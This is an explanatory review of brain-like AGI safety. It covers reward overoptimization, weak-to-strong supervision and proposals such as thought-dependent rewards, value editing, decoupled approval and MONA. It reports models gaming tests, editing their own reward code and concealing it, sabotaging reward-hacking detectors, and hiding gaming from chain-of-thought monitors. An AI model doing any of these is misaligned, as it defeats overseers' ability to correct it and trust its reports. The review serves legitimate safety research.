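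Language-model critics make this less obvious kind of error. During training, a critic may estimate how likely a half-written answer is to succeed. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compares these estimates with how often the model succeeds when it finishes the same half-written answer several times. The true chance of success changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's estimate stayed comparatively flat. An evaluator with this fault would score a trading plan about the same before and after the step that ruins it. Training the critic on only three well-separated points in each answer reduced the problem. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that accuracy improved more with size in critics that generate their estimates as a language model generates text than in standard critics.

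### Larger learners and flawed rewards

An accurate critic doesn't help if the reward itself is flawed. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed hand-written rewards more. In one simulation, of self-driving cars on a motorway, the designer wanted short journeys but the reward was based on high average speed. Agents with larger networks learned to stop other cars from joining the motorway, which kept the traffic already on it moving quickly but left the other cars waiting on the slip road.

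Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. Of the experiments covered here, this one comes closest to varying the learner's size while keeping a small hand-written reward fixed. It supports the worry that such a reward is less able to control a larger learner, but only for rewards that already had a flaw the learner could exploit.

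Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect with learned graders. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to supply the true, or "gold", score. They trained smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it from 90,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They then trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to score well with one of these graders, which stayed fixed.

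Gao and colleagues tracked how far the model had moved from its original behaviour. Their measure, $d$, is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the grader picks one. In reinforcement learning, the grader's scores change the model itself. The gold score followed these curves:

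$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much the grader helps at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly its flaws reduce that gain. Both values differ between the two methods. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Past the peak, the grader's score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

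Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The gold score then peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which takes about 150 answers per question. Doubling $\beta$ halves the peak and moves it to about six answers. Larger graders gave higher gold scores, and in reinforcement learning nearly all of the improvement came through a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

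"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained against a grader with 12 million. The learners were therefore 100 and 500 times the grader's size. The larger model gained less from training because it started out better, but it didn't exploit the grader more. The gap between the grader's score and the gold score, which came from a larger reward model standing in for human judgment, was almost the same for both learners. The gold score also peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. This is evidence against the idea that a large difference in size makes the small part lose control, but it comes from only two sizes of learner, and neither could plan around its grader as a capable AGI might.

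The rise and fall also occurs without a separate grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as answer length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a model can move before its true score suffers, given the set of human comparisons behind the grader. Gao and colleagues had found that more data helped, but had no clean formula for the effect.

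The newest results complicate the finding about the learner's size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories. Graders with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters compared pairs of stories, and a 32-billion-parameter grader trained on Reddit votes supplied the reference, or "gold", judgments. Under graders that reasoned before answering, the gold rating of an 8-billion-parameter story-writing model peaked near step 130 of training, while that of a 4-billion-parameter model peaked near step 320.

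This may not contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured the distance a model had moved rather than the number of training steps. A larger model could cover the same distance in fewer steps. Even so, designers who fixed the training length in advance would be more likely to overshoot with a larger model.

Raychev and colleagues also found that training with a more accurate grader often produced a worse writer. Graders that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold grader on a fixed set of human stories more often than graders that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writers trained with the immediate graders reached higher gold ratings. With a reasoning grader and a writer of 4 billion parameters each, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the writer at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its later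 self. The two kinds of grader had also been trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference in ratings.

The reason for testing a grader during training also applies to hand-written rewards. A grader's accuracy on old examples is weak evidence of how well it will judge the stories a writer produces while learning to score well. The bank program gave sensible rewards during months of honest trading, but those months didn't show how it would respond to a loan. In these experiments, making the grader larger helped even when it was already larger than the writer, and a designer who uses a small reward circuit gives up that advantage.

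### Weak teachers and strong students

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what a strong model learns from a weaker teacher in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new questions, mistakes included. A much larger model learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closed:

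$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On standard language tasks, with the weakest teachers and the strongest student, ordinary training recovered about 25% of the gap. Recovery rose to nearly 80% when training also reinforced the student's own confident answers. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. This is the least encouraging result for control, because developers use such predictions as rewards.

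The better results are encouraging about the difference in size, since they show that a large learner can learn the intended task from a weak teacher's imperfect labels. But the students had already been trained on a vast amount of human text, so they probably had the right concept and needed the labels only to identify it. A brain-like AGI would have to form its own concepts, and might never form one that matches what its programmers meant by honest trading. The students were also trained to copy the teacher's labels, so they gained nothing by finding its mistakes, whereas an agent trained on reward gets more of it by finding plans that the grader overrates.

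Later studies identified limits to this kind of supervision. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that students gain more when they and their teachers make different mistakes, and that capable models' mistakes are becoming more alike. The same year, Joshua Engels and colleagues used games to estimate how well weaker systems could oversee stronger ones. With the same gap of 400 Elo points, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debates but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, so the amount of control varied a good deal with the task.

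### Models that game or alter their grading

The learner couldn't alter any of the flawed graders described so far. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that had learned to game simple tasks would go on to alter its own reward. They trained it on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattery to false records of completed work. In the final test, which wasn't part of its training, the model could edit a mock-up of its reward code.

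The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also took steps to hide the change. A comparison model that hadn't trained on the series of tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials. When Denison and colleagues trained the first model to stop gaming the easier tasks, it still tampered, but less often. Tampering was rare, and the researchers had arranged the tasks to encourage it, but the model had never received a reward for it. The experiment is therefore some evidence against the view that an agent will do only what its training has directly strengthened.

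Ordinary gaming soon became much more common, even without a special series of tasks. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had gamed its scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3 gamed the research tasks more often because it could see all of the scoring code.

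Coding tasks like these resemble the two-part design in that the reward often comes from a short script that runs some tests, and the learner is vastly larger than the script. The script can check whether a program passes the tests, but not whether it does what the user wanted.

In November 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid published a study of what else a model learns when it games such scripts. The team gave a model documents describing how models game coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process that could be gamed. Once the model was gaming more than 2% of its attempts, its misbehaviour scores rose on all six of the team's tests, none of which was a coding task from the training. In one test, the model tried in 12% of attempts to sabotage software for detecting reward hacking. A comparison model whose training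 discouraged gaming showed no such rise.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also weakened the link between gaming and wider misconduct. When they told the model during training that gaming was acceptable, it gamed the tasks almost every time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same with and without this instruction, so the difference probably came from what the model had learned from human text, in which people who cheat against instructions tend to do other bad things. A brain-like AGI without such training might not make this connection. The study is therefore better evidence that short scripts fail to prevent gaming than that gaming would corrupt an AGI's other motives.

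The wider effect also varies between models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute using openly available models, found consistent gaming across the models it tested, and serious misconduct on some tests but not at consistently high rates. When the researchers added a penalty for moving far from the original model, the model still learned to game its tasks, but its written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

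Models trained to game minor tasks can also start gaming serious ones, even without a reward. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on examples of gaming that did little harm. Successful gaming rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where it would do serious harm. Training only on tasks without oversight raised gaming from 23% to 50% on tasks where it required evading oversight. Several models without this training, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.0, gamed more than half of the tasks that involved both serious harm and evasion. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so these rates don't show how often models behave this way in normal use.

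These studies give some support to Byrnes's step from small frauds to large ambitions, but they don't show long-term ambition itself. The models gamed the tasks they were given, and nobody tested whether they had goals beyond those tasks.

### When the penalty reaches the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so overseers can check the reasoning as well as the result. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, researchers read this reasoning and caught a frontier model gaming its tasks during training. When they added a penalty for such thoughts to the reward, the model kept gaming some of its tasks but stopped mentioning its intention.

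Google got a similar result when it mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which come from a small run that didn't contribute to any released model.

| Measure | Change during training |
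|---|---|
| Words associated with gaming, in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features associated with gaming, in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of gaming that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model mostly changed the wording of its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the features in the solutions are a fair guide to how often the model gamed its tasks, unmentioned gaming roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned gaming fell by only about 10%.

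The report also describes a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model mentioned gaming about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the silence. The comparison isn't a full experiment, because Google analysed existing runs. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), which quotes the passage, adds that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't yet exist.

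This is the weakness that Byrnes's reader pointed out in detectors of thoughts. But written reasoning is a poor substitute for the inner signals in Byrnes's design. A model can do part of its thinking without writing it down, so it can change the text without changing the plan. If a predictor received its inputs directly from the learned world model, those inputs would be harder to change without changing the thinking, though nobody has tested whether the predictor would stay accurate under the same pressure.

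### What a direct test would need

Each kind of experiment includes some parts of the brain-like design and leaves out others.

| System | Reward | Learned evaluator chooses the actions | Keeps learning in use | Agent can interfere with its grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agents | Short fixed program | Yes | No | No |
| Language models with a learned grader | Large trained model | No | No | No |
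| Language models on coding tasks | Often a short script | No | No | Sometimes |
| Brain-like AGI | Small fixed circuit with its own senses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third column matters most for predictor drift. Developers usually discard a language model's critic after training, and some training methods don't use one. Such a model can game its reward, but it has no evaluator that could drift from the reward while the model is in use. The Atari agents do act on a learned evaluator, but they receive every change in the game's score. They never have to judge a plan whose outcome is years away, or one that would change the reward program.

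None of these systems has an override like the one in Byrnes's enzyme circuit, but a small experiment with one looks feasible with current tools. Researchers could keep the reward program and its sensors fixed, train evaluators of several sizes throughout the agent's run, and compare each evaluator's scores with the rewards that follow. They could then make overrides rarer, or give the agent a way to affect a sensor, and see whether the larger evaluators fail sooner. This would separate the effect of size from the effects of a flawed reward and an exposed sensor, which the existing studies mostly can't do.

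## Proposals for keeping the reward circuit in charge

In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes two rough plans for giving a brain-like AGI the motives its programmers intended. One is to edit its desires directly, and the other is to write a better reward function, modelled on the drives that lead people to care about one another. He has worked mainly on the reward function and doesn't claim to have solved the problem with either plan. Other researchers would change how the agent learns from its reward.

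### Rewards that depend on thoughts

A reward that depends only on outward behaviour can't penalise a fraud that nobody notices. Byrnes therefore wants part of the reward to depend on what the agent is thinking, as it does in human compassion. The thought of a friend in pain is unpleasant even when the friend is far away. A fixed circuit somehow produces that unpleasantness, even though the brain has to learn the concept "friend".

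Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes a mechanism, which he updated in a preprint in May 2026. It works roughly like this:

1. The brainstem has crude innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and some kinds of touch. They switch on an internal signal that means "I am thinking of another person".
2. A predictor learns which thoughts go with that signal, so that later the mere thought of a person can switch it on.
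3. The predictor learns only while the innate detectors are responding to someone. The rest of the time its learning rate is zero, but it stays active.
4. When the signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Other predictors have already learned how the person's concepts of pleasure and pain match their own bodily states. For a fraction of a second those concepts describe the other person, so the predictors' output reflects how that person seems to feel.
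5. The steering subsystem converts this output into reward. A friend's apparent pleasure feels good and a friend's pain feels bad, while for an enemy the signs are reversed. The effect is stronger when the encounter feels important.

Switching off the predictor's learning when nobody is present keeps compassion from fading. Suppose the predictor's output is 0.9 for the thought of a friend who lives abroad. If the predictor also learned from each such thought that no person was present, at a learning rate of 0.1, its output would drop below 0.1 after 21 thoughts. With learning off, it stays at 0.9. PVLV's filter also restricts when an evaluator learns, but a learned expectation helps to open and close that filter. In Byrnes's circuit, innate senses control when the predictor learns, so the predictor can't shut off its own corrections.

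In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes uses this mechanism to explain why he would refuse if Omega, an all-powerful being, offered him a bubble tea in exchange for an alien planet. The aliens are too far away for their fate ever to affect him, and if they have no faces and talk by gurgling, his innate detectors wouldn't respond even if he met one. But his predictor, trained on people he has met, responds to the idea of creatures suffering, which makes the thought of pressing the button to accept unpleasant. Accepting milder bargains from Omega wouldn't wear this reaction away, because the predictor doesn't learn when nobody is present. An AGI with a purely behavioural reward would have no comparable reaction.

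This kind of reward also comes earlier than an ordinary penalty, because it arrives while the AGI is still considering the plan.

Suppose the programmers give the trading AGI a predictor for fraud and train it only on accounts that auditors have examined in full. A fraud earns 10 points, and considering it subtracts 100 times the predictor's output. If the output is 0.8, the net reward is -70 points, whether or not an auditor would find the fraud. The predictor isn't trained on unaudited frauds, so it can't learn from them that fraud is harmless. But a fraud still has a positive net reward whenever the output is below 0.1, and a capable planner can search a great many plans for a fraud with an output that low.

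The proposal addresses the test of whether the agent behaves as its designer intended. The evidence for it is uneven. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, less so about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and he calls the compassion circuit speculative. Nobody has located the brain's signal for thinking of another person. To find it, he suggests identifying the brainstem's face detector and tracing its outputs. He also cites a 2014 experiment in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. He acknowledges that a simpler rule, such as an innate reward for hearing a happy squeak, could explain this result.

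One reader guessed that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing Omega's button. Byrnes agreed, since his argument requires only that some people would stop.

### Learning to avoid the detector

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had roughly this effect. Byrnes accepts the warning for language models, but argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that a brain-like design avoids the most direct form of the problem.

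His reason is that brains store beliefs and desires separately and train them differently. The world model learns by predicting sensory input, while reward trains the evaluator. A penalty can therefore make the AGI dislike fraud, but it can't directly reshape the concept of fraud so that the detector no longer recognises it. In a language model, the same training update can change both beliefs and desires.

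On 13 February 2026 Byrnes weakened this claim. Suppose the AGI already knows two ways to deceive its programmers, and only one sets off the alarm. The penalty doesn't create the quiet method, but if the AGI happens to try it, the reward will make the AGI more likely to use it again. A partly quiet plan might also get slightly more reward than a noisy one, gradually leading the AGI towards the quiet method.

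People do something similar with compassion. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says that people constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that they tend to do whichever feels better. A commuter who has learned not to think about a beggar's feelings still knows that the beggar is cold, but that knowledge no longer triggers the innate reaction.

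One reader suggested building the same separation into language models with gradient routing, a technique that confines chosen training updates to chosen parts of a network. This would only work if a language model has separable parts for beliefs and desires, and nobody knows whether one does. The interpretability company Goodfire has tried a simpler method, which two of its staff describe in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. A small detector reads a language model's internal activity for signs that the model is making things up, and Goodfire used the detector's output as a source of reward. This shows that a reward can depend on a large network's internal state. But a model that makes things up isn't necessarily trying to hide it, so the method hasn't been tested on the harder case of a model that is.

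### What Byrnes would now put in the reward function

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* imagines that programmers have built a ruthless brain-like AGI and ask Byrnes what reward function to give it. He would start with two human drives. *Sympathy Reward* is the compassion mechanism. *Approval Reward* comes from the same circuit when the other person is thinking about you, as during eye contact, and it makes you want your friends to think well of you. He would leave out the versions of these drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

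Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AGI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this by making the AGI take pride in being honest and in respecting what people want for themselves. He argues that there must be a strength at which sympathy has an effect without overriding every other motive, but he doesn't know how to find it.

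The AGI might also care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. In people, innate detectors determine whose feelings matter in clear cases, and experience and culture determine the rest, so two people can disagree about whether a fly's feelings matter.

Byrnes is also unsure whether approval would work on something far more powerful than the people approving. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence might be able to tell lies that nobody could catch. He decides that fear of discovery isn't his main motive for honesty, because he will happily annoy people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is sure he's right. He thinks he takes pride in honesty itself, and that such pride can survive a large difference in power, but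 only if it forms in the right way.

Byrnes thinks it would be a mistake to reward the AGI for winning a chosen person's approval, because it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He would rather start with an innate dislike of confusion and let it grow into pride in working things out and telling people about them, which is how he explains his own character. The AGI would study the risks from later AI systems and advise people, but would not act on its own. Byrnes calls this his favourite plan but says he expects it to fail. The AGI might be wrong, or people might ignore it even if it is right.

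### Setting a value by hand

Programmers could instead bypass the reward and write a desire into the learned evaluator. Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, introduces the idea with someone whose greatest hero declares that the moon is wonderful. The admirer starts gazing at the moon, collects moon-themed cards and would fight a villain who planned to blow it up. One change to the value of one concept has altered a whole range of plans. In a simple model of why, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

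$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of concept $i$, and $a_i$ is its share of the thought. If the value of "moon" rises from 0 to 10 and "moon" makes up half the thought of a moon poster, the poster's value rises by 5, even though the admirer has never enjoyed such a poster.

Byrnes's example for an AGI is the concept of "human flourishing". The programmers would let the AGI learn the concept, find the units that represent it in the AGI's world model, and set the concept's value extremely high. They would then limit later updates so that this value could never fade and no other could rival it.

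Seth Herd, who helped build the 2020 version of PVLV, bases a similar plan on the dopamine system in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023). He would prompt the AGI to think about helping people get what they want, then press a "set value to max" button that strengthens the connections from the active concepts to the critic. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proposed in *Just Retarget the Search* (2022) that programmers find the general planning process inside a trained network and point it at a goal they choose. As *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains, Wentworth expects beliefs and desires to emerge together in one large learned structure, while Byrnes expects the source code to keep them apart.

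All three versions make the agent behave as intended by no longer requiring the evaluator to track the reward. The edited value has to survive even when the reward circuit would correct it, so the programmers' edit controls the agent instead of the circuit. The edit should also weaken the motive for tampering. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't tape a paper circle to the ceiling and alter their own brain to believe it was the moon, because that plan scores badly by their current values. An AGI that values flourishing, rather than a signal that reports it, would reject tampering with the signal for the same reason.

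Finding the units that represent a concept such as "human flourishing" is difficult. One way is to play the AGI videos and record which units respond when somebody says the phrase, but those units might represent a person saying the words rather than flourishing itself. The programmers would have to check what else activates them. A concept such as "I am being helpful" is harder still to find, because the programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and an AGI that was only pretending would look the same.

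If the programmers set all the other values to zero, the AGI might not bother to recharge its batteries. Byrnes suggests letting the old values fade while the AGI learns new ones for whatever helps people flourish. Those new values would be desires too, and nothing in the code would mark them as means to an end, so the AGI might eventually put them ahead of flourishing itself. The programmers also have to make the edit after the AGI understands flourishing but before it can hide its thoughts or copy itself.

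A reader of Herd's proposal raised a different problem, that editing the critic could leave some of an agent's habits in place. Someone who has never taken heroin avoids it even though their reward circuitry would rate it very highly, so preferences depend on history and habits as well as on the critic. Herd replied that the critic still scores the outcomes an agent foresees when it plans, which is when a capable agent is most dangerous. But he doesn't think the edit would solve everything, and he worries that the system's values could shift once it is out of human control.

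Byrnes's 2026 revisions add doubts about whether researchers could interpret what the AGI has learned at all. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* points out that researchers might never put some learned knowledge into words, such as a charming salesperson's thousands of small habits. Even if they could decode any single piece of this knowledge, there would be millions of pieces, and the AGI would keep changing them. A company that kept pausing its AGI to check would fall behind a competitor that didn't.

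### When the chosen concept changes

The main objection to editing is that the concept behind the desire shifts as the AGI learns, as it does with frozen desires. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which might count as helping them flourish in some ways and harming them in others. Without human social instincts to consult, an edited AGI might decide almost at random, or come to dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its muddled concept with clearer new ones, which would start with a value of zero and leave it indifferent to people.

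The world could become very different from anything in the AGI's training, partly because of the AGI's own inventions. Some researchers hope to find concepts precise enough to keep their meaning in any future. Byrnes doesn't rule this out, but he knows of none that is precise, safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting the world from other AGIs.

Researchers also disagree about how bad the failure would be. Some expect human extinction, and others expect a decent future that is much worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the darker view, partly because he thinks many ordinary ideas about what is good rest on confused concepts that wouldn't survive better understanding. He admits this is more a feeling than an argument. He has become more pessimistic about his own plan since 2023.

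### Stopping or pausing the training of desires

If continued training teaches the AGI to exploit its reward, the programmers could stop training its desires while its world model keeps learning. Byrnes thinks this would make it somewhat less capable, since learned values also store useful habits. The programmers could let those habits keep changing, as long as the habits stayed too weak to override the main desires.

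Stopping at a fixed time fails if the AGI learns the wrong desire first. Wentworth's *Alignment by Default* (2020) describes the intended desire as simpler than the ways of exploiting the training process, so a learner would find it first, and some added noise would help the learner keep it. But if Byrnes is right that an AGI would learn to avoid getting caught before it learned not to mislead people, it would go wrong from its first update, so no stopping time would be early enough.

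Penalising a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, as developers of language models often do, wouldn't solve the problem either. The penalty restricts the system's behaviour, but Byrnes wants to restrict only changes in its motivations, because he expects a useful AGI to do things nobody has done before.

He therefore prefers to pause some updates and allow others. The compassion predictor, for example, learns only when the senses supply good evidence about people. Another example is to let desires keep changing but cap their strength below that of a value the programmers have edited. A designer who followed the compassion example would train desires only where the reward is trustworthy. The trading AGI might learn only from fully audited accounts. This helps only if the lessons from those accounts carry over to other accounts, and they might not.

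Byrnes added a point in January 2026 that makes pausing look more necessary. Programmers choose an AGI's "childhood", but they can't control what it learns once it works in the real world. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he compares this to children who move to a distant city and gradually drop the habits their parents taught them. If the AGI's desires keep updating, a careful upbringing will matter less and less, and the AGI's later behaviour will depend mostly on the reward function and the world.

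In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls the choice between training desires too much and too little the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". He also describes a related dilemma in which programmers who lock in a value such as "torture is bad" get an AGI whose morals can't develop and may fail in unfamiliar circumstances, but if they lock in nothing, they can't predict what it will come to want.

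Full training has one advantage over freezing an agent's desires, which leaves them path-dependent. If an agent's desires closely match its reward function, people can read the function and work out some of the ways the agent might exploit it.

### Cutting the path from action to reward

An agent learns to tamper with its feedback when the tampering improves the rating of the action that caused it. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind broke this link in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step the agent picks two actions independently. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other, and the rating changes only how likely the agent is to choose the rated action in future.

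Suppose the supervisor rates honest trading at 1 and forging the bank's report at −1, but a forged report adds 10 to whatever rating comes back. Under ordinary training, forging scores 9 and trading scores 1, so the AGI learns to forge. Under decoupled approval, the bonus depends on what the AGI did and not on what it asked about. If $A(q)$ is the honest rating of action $q$ and $\bar C$ is the average bonus from tampering, then

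$$\text{average rating of } q = A(q) + \bar C$$

If the AGI forges half the time, $\bar C$ is 5. Trading then averages 6 and forging averages 4. Trading stays 2 points ahead, the same as with honest feedback, no matter how large the bonus is.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent received feedback through objects it could move. Standard agents learned to interfere with the feedback, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task. This is direct evidence on reward tampering, but whether the method works depends on what kind of tampering is possible. If the AGI could raise only the answers to questions about forging, forging would average 4 and trading would stay at 1. A capable agent would have good reason to look for a way to do this.

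The supervisor also has to judge an action that the agent hasn't taken, including its long-term consequences. A hand-written circuit that senses sugar or a bank balance can't do that, because the action hasn't produced anything to sense. Decoupled approval therefore needs a person or a learned model in the steering role.

*MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with schemes that take several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA drops the forecast from the usual TD target, $r + \gamma V(s')$, and adds an overseer's judgment of how promising the step looks:

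$$\text{target} = r + \text{approval}$$

The overseer supplies the foresight, and the agent gains nothing from preparing a trick whose payoff comes later.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA prevented this because the reward for passing no longer reached the step in which the model wrote the tests. In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box and then push in extra boxes. MONA prevented this too, and the researchers didn't need to detect either trick to stop it.

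Removing $V(s')$ also removes bootstrapping, so the evaluator can't drift by training on its own forecasts. But MONA doesn't stop a trick that gets reward within a single step, and the agent can learn a long plan only if the overseer can see why each step is worth taking.

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes objects to methods of this kind because he thinks an AGI with no preferences about the distant future would achieve little, and a less cautious company would overtake its makers by building an AGI that had such preferences. This is mainly an argument about competition and does not dispute the experimental results. It also depends on how much an overseer's foresight can replace the agent's own. However, Byrnes thinks that people get a great deal done with a mixture of long-term aims and other motives, and that an AGI might do the same.

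### A larger or partly learned steering subsystem

If a short program leaves out too much, designers could write a longer one or let part of it learn. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests building the person detectors from ordinary trained classifiers, which can already recognise faces and speech much better than he thinks the brainstem does. The programmers could also choose whose approval the AGI seeks, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire. He would tune the detectors to respond to people but not animals, and rely on people's wishes to protect animals.

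Detecting feelings is harder, and Byrnes considers three ways to do it. The AGI could have humanlike emotions itself and use them to recognise other people's. Programmers could look for emotion concepts in an AGI that has watched many videos of people, and label them. They could also write the concepts by hand, but he thinks this may not make sense, because most of the work is in connecting each feeling to everything else in the world. He leans towards finding and labelling the concepts, but they would shift as the AGI learned, which brings back his updating dilemma.

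In experiments with language models, Gao and colleagues found that larger graders were harder to exploit, which supports a larger steering subsystem up to a point. But a learned grader has to be trained. If the designers then freeze it, its mistakes remain while the agent searches for situations that trigger them. A frozen face detector, for example, might respond to a shop mannequin or to a pattern that no person would take for a face. If the grader keeps learning, whatever trains it becomes the real steering subsystem, and the agent can try to influence that instead. In the brain, this regress stops at the innate detectors, which are small and crude but don't depend on anything the learner can rewrite.

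Extra size also fails to prevent tampering, as the magic-box argument implies, but a larger model might compare several sources of input and notice when they disagree.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Test it mainly addresses | Has anyone built it? | Main unanswered objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought-dependent reward with sensor-gated learning | Agent behaves as intended | In part: Goodfire rewarded a language model using a detector of its internal activity | The agent can learn plans, or habits of attention, that the detector misses |
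| Setting a learned value by hand | Agent behaves as intended | Not in a brain-like AGI | The chosen concept changes as the agent learns |
| Stopping the training of desires at a fixed time | Agent behaves as intended | Common in ordinary machine learning, but not in a brain-like AGI | The agent may learn the wrong desire first |
| Pausing some updates to desires | Agent behaves as intended | Not in a brain-like AGI; Byrnes thinks human compassion works this way | Lessons from trustworthy situations may not carry over to others |
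| Decoupled approval | Agent doesn't tamper with the reward | Yes, in a simulated 3D world | The agent may find tampering that favours particular answers |
| MONA | Agent behaves as intended and doesn't tamper, over several steps | Yes, with language models and in a grid world | The agent's foresight is limited to what the overseer can judge |
| Larger or partly learned steering subsystem | Agent behaves as intended | Yes, as graders for language models | The learned part needs a reliable teacher of its own |
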